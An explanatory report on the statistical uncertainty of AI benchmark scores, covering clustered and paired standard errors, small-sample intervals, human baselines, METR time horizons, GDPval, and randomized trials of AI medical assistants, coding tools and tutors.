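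Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why it helps to separate the variance within questions from the variance between them. The models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, their results varied less across repeated trials of the same question and more from one question to another. Repeated trials would therefore make the Formal Fallacies score more precise, while a more precise score on the table problems would mainly require more questions.

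The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The formula assumes that item difficulties follow a normal distribution and that the same items are hard for every model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes the second assumption by placing models and items on a map and subtracting the distance between them from the log odds. A model strong in law and weak in mathematics would then sit near the law questions. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, but a small benchmark provides little data for these checks. The two standard errors are usually enough for one model on one benchmark. A mixed model is more useful when an evaluator has every model's result on every item.

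### Items that come in groups

All these formulas treat the items as independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. The standard error then grows by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 200 tax questions come from 50 customers, four each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1.38. A margin of 5 points becomes almost 7.

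Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between results in the same group, as estimated from the data. For Anthropic models, they were 1.1 times as large as ordinary standard errors on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, both reading tests. They were 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same 250 problems in several languages.

The number of groups can matter more than the number of items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each word problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

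Corrections that rely on the test's own data need a fair number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates to estimate the uncertainty, the intervals for the 10-template test contained the true score 85% of the time. For 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two software projects, the same method produced intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project, the method never worked because there was no second project to compare it with.

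Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the interval by the factor above. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few templates, and to about 95% on SWE-bench. It worked less well for a score that counts an item as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

### Small samples

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the chance error of an average well when there are many items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation is poor when there are few. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation.) If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 18 right, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. In the paper's simulations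 with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval for a single score:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96. For 18 right out of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%, and for 20 out of 20 it is 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely is almost the same for 18 out of 20. Both methods assume one trial per independent item, so 20 items with five trials each do not count as 100 independent items.

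Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which draws new random samples from the observed results and measures how much the score changes. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same conclusion for tests with fewer than 100 items, and his software does not compute statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

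Researchers disagree about how many items are needed for the normal approximation to be safe. Wang accepts it above 100, and Bowyer and colleagues want a few hundred. This hardly matters for single scores, because the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and works for large samples too.

### Comparing two models

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a real difference. Suppose model A scores 84% and model B scores 80% on the same 500 questions. Their intervals, 81% to 87% and 76% to 84%, overlap. If each model had answered a different set of 500 questions, the interval for the difference would run from −0.8 to 8.8 points, which includes zero.

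Since both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can look at the items on which they disagree. Say A alone was right on 35 items and B alone on 15. If d is the share of items on which they disagree and δ is the difference in scores, then

standard error of the paired difference = √((d − δ²) / n)

With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.04, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7. The paired comparison detects a difference that the separate scores couldn't, because items that were easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

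When only a few items separate two models, counting the items on which they disagree is enough to judge how uncertain the gap is. Claude Opus 5 led the next model on SWE-bench Verified by three tasks. If the two disagreed on 19 tasks, Opus 5 solved 11 of them and the other model solved 8. Two equally good models would split 19 disagreements at least that unevenly about 65% of the time.

Pairing requires each model's result on every item, which developers often don't publish. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that with one attempt per item, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. For models scoring around 90% on 198 items, that is 2.1 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be luck.

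Pairing works best with repeated trials. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one trial per item needs a gap of 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many trials reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a mixed model to compare several models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It found no strong evidence that four of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. To claim that a cheaper model is as good, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference that excludes any gap large enough to matter. An evaluator who compares many pairs also has to widen the intervals, because a large difference is more likely to appear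 by chance among many comparisons.

### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out before the test whether it is large enough. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. For a paired comparison with one trial per item, Miller's formula comes to approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

To detect a 3-point difference between models that disagree on 10% of the items, the test needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03², or roughly 870 items. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Detecting a 1-point difference takes nine times as many items, about 7,800. With 198 items, the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time is 6.3 points.

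Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which he calculates that 969 are needed. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. His advice is still reasonable for anyone who wants to detect differences of 3 points.

### Uncertainty that the formulas leave out

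These intervals cover only chance in the choice of items and in the model's answers, not the effect of the evaluator's own choices, such as prompt style. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested Mixtral-8x7B on school science questions with two common prompt styles. It scored 56.7% with one and 81.3% with the other, each with a margin of less than 3 points. Mixtral is an old model, and current ones seem less sensitive to wording on simple tests. But a small margin still doesn't show that a model would score about the same with a different prompt.

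Automated grading adds uncertainty too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the grading model and the wording of its instructions in tasks about safety and political ideology. Standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small. Adding items made the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrowed while the score stayed off by the same amount.

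A grader can agree closely with people and still produce spurious differences between scores. Arawjo found that for many numerical scores, the chance of a spurious difference was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because even a slight bias can look statistically significant when the grader has little random error. He recommends using prediction-powered inference to correct every comparison with a sample of human marks. To show how much choices such as the prompt affect the score, an evaluator can run the test with several reasonable versions and report the spread.

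### Average success and consistency

Even a precise average doesn't show how often a system will do the same task correctly every time. If an agent succeeds on 80% of trials and the trials are independent, its chance of at least one success in five (called pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, but its chance of five successes in five (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A high pass@5 is enough for a user who can recognize a right answer, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs a high pass^5.

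Both figures depend on how the failures are spread over the items. The table compares two agents with the same average.

| Measure | Succeeds 80% of the time on every item | Always succeeds on 80% of items, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five | 33% | 80% |
| B and W | 0 and 0.16 | 0.16 and 0 |

An evaluator who has run five trials per item can report all these measures at no extra cost.

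### The agent reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report a later version of the study that the Princeton researchers cited in their comment to NIST. They drew on how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control to identify four dimensions with twelve measures. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to 26 tasks after an earlier audit found errors in the other 24.

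| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Low for all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was and compared this with the result | Confidence now matches success rates better, but on GAIA it is no better at telling successes from failures |
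| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

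Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and it equals 1 − 4W with many runs. With only five runs it is biased upward, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. It also isn't fully independent of accuracy, although the researchers present it that way. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can't score below 0.64, while one with a rate of 50% can score anything from 0 to 1, so a low score is more striking when the agent is accurate.

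The study has weaknesses that bear on its main conclusion. With 26 tasks, a success rate of 80% can have a margin of error of up to 15 points, so the τ-bench results can't distinguish models with similar scores. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes one source of variation and may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The general trend is better supported than any ranking of the models, because it appears across three developers and two years of releases. The International Network refers readers to the study for guidance on agents' reliability.

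*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asks for repeated trials. It also asks NIST to warn evaluators against presenting a single run as evidence of reliable ability and against assuming that a more accurate model is more reliable. It recommends that reports give the variation between runs on each task and the worst outcomes as well as the average, and that claims specify whether a person will check the agent's work. At a 90% success rate, a coding assistant can be useful because a programmer reviews its output, but an agent that handles 20 independent requests alone has an 88% chance of failing at least one.

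Another reason NIST asks for repeated trials is that its formulas can't separate W from B without them. Five runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but too few to judge a single task, because an agent that succeeds 55% of the time will pass all five runs about one time in twenty.

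## Comparing a model with people

Developers often compare a model's results with people's, using phrases such as "at expert level" or "better than doctors". Such a claim depends as much on the people's score as on the model's, but reports often include little detail about how the people's score was measured.

### What a human baseline requires

A human baseline is the score people get on the same test as the model. In the full version of the tax advertisement, the assistant answered 84% of the questions correctly and the firm's own staff answered 88%. That four-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing who the staff were. They could be trainees, ordinary accountants or the firm's two best specialists, and a vendor could call any of them experts. Scores also depend on how people were recruited and paid. Volunteers who enjoy tax puzzles probably do better than the average accountant,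 and people paid by the question have a reason to hurry.

The conditions should also match, or the report should state how they differ. If the assistant can search the web and the accountants can't open the tax code, the test partly measures access to information. The people and the model should answer the same questions, and the same grader should score both. If a firm gives its accountants only the questions that were difficult for the assistant, it can't compare their score with the assistant's overall score.

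An evaluator also has to decide how to combine the people's answers. Suppose five accountants are each right 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 84%, but if they vote on each question, the majority is right about 97% of the time. An assistant that scores 90% is more accurate than the average accountant but less accurate than the majority vote.

The number of people tested limits the precision of the baseline, however many questions each person answers. If accountants' true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average of three accountants has a margin of error of about 9 points from differences between accountants alone. With 25 accountants, it is about 3 points.

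*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for human baselines that would suit most other fields. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications, and how the developer recruited them
- statistics on their performance, and any differences between their test and the model's
- the conditions of their test, including the resources they could use.

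A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgments. Allowing this is sensible because qualified people can be scarce and expensive.

Many published benchmarks would fail this checklist. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit for the people and one stated the resolution of their screens. The other benchmark developers may have controlled these conditions without reporting them, but a reader can't tell whether people missed a detail because they couldn't recognize it or because they had too little time or too small a screen. Model developers' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025)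 compared three of them from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science that compared its AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

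Microsoft had introduced the method in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. An ordinary medical exam question describes all the important findings and asks for the diagnosis, so somebody else has already decided which findings matter. The preprint turned 304 of the journal's cases into simulated encounters that leave this decision to the physician or AI:

1. The physician or AI reads a short description of the patient.
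2. They ask questions and order tests. A language model acting as gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when somebody asks for it.
3. They commit to a final diagnosis.
4. The evaluators score the accuracy of the diagnosis and add up the cost of the visits and tests.

The cost matters because ordering every possible test would uncover most of the findings. MAI-DxO is software that runs on top of a language model and simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose tests.

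The physicians in the 2025 version were at a disadvantage. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reports that 21 physicians from the US and UK averaged 20% accuracy. They worked alone and, as Medical Economics pointed out, without their usual resources. Microsoft also tested only complex cases, which a generalist would often refer to a specialist.

The Science study partly answers both objections by supplying reference materials and adding emergency cases. Physicians scored 16 points higher on the journal's cases than in 2025. The reference materials may account for some of that increase, but different physicians or cases could also explain it. The AI led by 47 points on the very hard cases and by 33 on the emergency ones, so a reader who saw only the first result would overestimate its advantage in everyday medicine. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance, because the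 margin of error for each would be less than 18 points even if each side had attempted only 50 cases of each kind.

The design supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases like these more accurately than generalist physicians do under the study's conditions. It doesn't support the broader claim that the system is better than doctors, because the physicians weren't specialists in each patient's disease and nobody had to examine or interview a real patient. Rare diseases are also far more common in these very hard cases than among ordinary patients, so a system that suspects them too readily might do well in the study but order needless tests in practice. Testing whether the system helps physicians make better diagnoses would require a trial in which they use it.

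### How METR computes a time horizon

Percentage scores are hard to compare across tests because they depend on the difficulty of the items. The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), uses human working time as its scale instead. METR computes it in three steps.

First, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. In the 2025 paper, they earned extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours, according to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful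 attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

Second, METR runs the model on the tasks, with six independent attempts at each, and records which attempts succeed.

Third, it fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. The 80% time horizon, h₈₀, is the task length at which the curve reaches 80%:

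log₂ h₈₀ = log₂ h − 1.39/β

Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.7. The model's chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task, 67% on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that needs an agent to succeed most of the time, though the agent would still fail about one in five tasks of that length.

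The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not the model. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can also have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

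### The 2026 estimates

Time horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both released in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

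That interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve has to extend beyond the data to reach 50%. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

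Small choices in the analysis then have larger effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or growth of a little more than threefold a year.

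### How far to trust the human times

Any error in the human times causes an error in the horizon. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an employee would need in ordinary work, because its contractors don't know the project as well. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

The times may also be too short because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who worked for hours and then gave up, and those people were probably slower. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 15 to 18 hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3, so 12 hours could become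 about 28 or 5.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Multiplying all the human times by the same number multiplies every model's horizon equally, so the growth rate stays the same. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

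The time a task takes people also isn't an even scale of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing horizons together with plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty.

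A larger limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks are mostly software, machine-learning and security problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs.

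For its November update, METR tested models on work that software can't score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

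### Blind comparison of finished work

When software can't score a model's work, an evaluator can ask professionals to compare it with a person's. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, does this for 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, including finance, government and health care. Professionals built its 1,320 tasks from their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. The finished work consists of documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files.

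As Epoch AI explains, a grader from the same field sees the task and two unlabelled products, one by the model and one by a human expert, and ranks them. The result is a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Blinding prevents graders from marking down a report merely because they know an AI wrote it, but they could still recognise a familiar AI writing style.

Results often combine wins and ties, which makes 50% a generous definition of matching an expert. Suppose two equally good accountants tie in 20% of comparisons. Each wins 40%, so each has 60% wins plus ties. In an update to GDPval's original results, the top model reached roughly 74%. It lost the other 26% or so, which means it won more often than it lost unless ties made up at least about 48% of comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win would avoid the problem, because two equals would then score 50% each.

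The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on presentations. Both the content of the tasks and the appearance of the files could have contributed to this gap. The model is old, but anyone buying a newer one still needs its result on the kind of work they plan to give it.

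GDPval's tasks are more realistic than exam questions, but each has a clear brief and ends with one product. An accountant preparing a client's return may have to discover that a document is missing, persuade the client to send it, and revise the return when the client remembers a second job. A model could write better reports than an accountant and still be unable to do these things. The result supports a claim about writing such reports from a complete brief, which is valuable but only part of the accountant's job.

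Tests on employers' own work give less favorable results. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. This is consistent with the GDPval results, because Epoch AI is one research organization with its own kinds of work, and its standard for employees may be higher than the quality of a typical expert's report.

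## Testing in real use

GDPval and the time horizon compare a model with a person who works separately. Most customers use a model themselves, so their results also depend on what they tell it and what they do with its answers.

Even a sound benchmark result may not carry over to real use. Customers may leave out relevant facts that a benchmark question would usually include, and they may misread or ignore an answer that a grader would mark right. Some people hardly use the product at all. An automated grader may also check less than an employer would. Models can also do better in real use than on a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that blocks automated visitors to a website, even though it could have done the rest of the work.

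A randomized trial can measure the gap. For the tax assistant, an evaluator could recruit 1,200 people, randomly assign half to use the assistant and half to use whatever they normally would, and give both groups the same tax problems. The evaluator would also give the problems directly to the assistant. Suppose the assistant alone gets 84% right, people using it get 70%, and the control group gets 65%. The assistant's users then score 14 points below the assistant alone and 5 points above the control group. Only the second figure supports a claim that the product helps customers, and a benchmark can't measure it because it has no control group. With 600 people in each group and one problem each, the margin of error on those 5 points is 5.3, so this trial would be slightly too small to rule out no benefit.

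### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

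The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use any method they would use at home, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

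| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and named a relevant condition more often. Its odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 2.13. If the people using models succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time.

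Some of the models' knowledge went unused because people didn't describe the scenario fully. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and people added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

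People also missed correct conditions when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. The researchers tried the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results were only weakly related to real people's results for choosing a course of action, and unrelated for naming conditions.

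The trial is strong evidence about these three models, because it was large and the researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance. But the participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was also much smaller for choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient's safety than naming the condition. On its own, Llama 3 was not significantly better at choosing one than the people who used it. All three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would do better with real users or only on benchmarks.

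### METR's trials with software developers

A trial can also go out of date because people change how they work. In the first half of 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This result is now out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025.

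In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR considers the data unreliable for a different reason.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 50% on the other half, and the two halves would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 30%. But if the developer submits only the first half, the measured saving will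 be 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one of them finished none of those tasks.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, or about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor high values. The higher figure indicates how much the missing tasks and developers could matter, though the author doesn't offer it as a best guess. Asking developers wouldn't settle the question, because METR's first trial showed that developers' estimates of their own speedup can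 be quite unreliable.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Setting fixed tasks would also stop developers from choosing which to submit, but the trial would then study work they hadn't chosen.

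### Whether a project would accept the code

Expert review of finished work avoids the need to recruit people to work without AI. METR (2025) tried it on 18 tasks from two large projects. Agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it was badly formatted, lacked tests or had other flaws.

METR then ran a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark graded by software tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They were not told the source of each patch.

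The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. With this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

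The adjustment is less certain than that standard error suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. Without any adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches on 27 tasks and found a valid one on only one task. The true rate could still be as high as about 18%, and OpenAI's audit had found many tests that were too narrow, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

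The result shows that a 60% score on this benchmark didn't mean a project could use 60% of the patches. The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a review.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. For the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grader checks whether the code works and changes only what it should, as well as its style and tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks from more projects. Its human solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

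| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Version 2.0 also separates models better. The six models in the table scored within 8 points of one another on version 1.1 and are now spread over 22 points.

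Under this scoring, a solution that fails an essential requirement gets zero and any other gets a weighted share of the points, so a score of 45% doesn't necessarily mean that 45% of a model's patches were good enough to merge. The best model reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks here are harder as well as more strictly graded, so the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the grading. METR's study is better evidence of the effect of grading because it changed the grader and kept the tasks the same.

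### Three trials of AI tutors

Even a randomized trial measures a product's effect only as the participants used it. Three trials of AI tutors, all published in 2026, had very different results.

- In Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students typically gain in a year. The stronger students gained most.
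- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, found small gains from the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were similar without the tutor, which students seldom used.
- At a US university, Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

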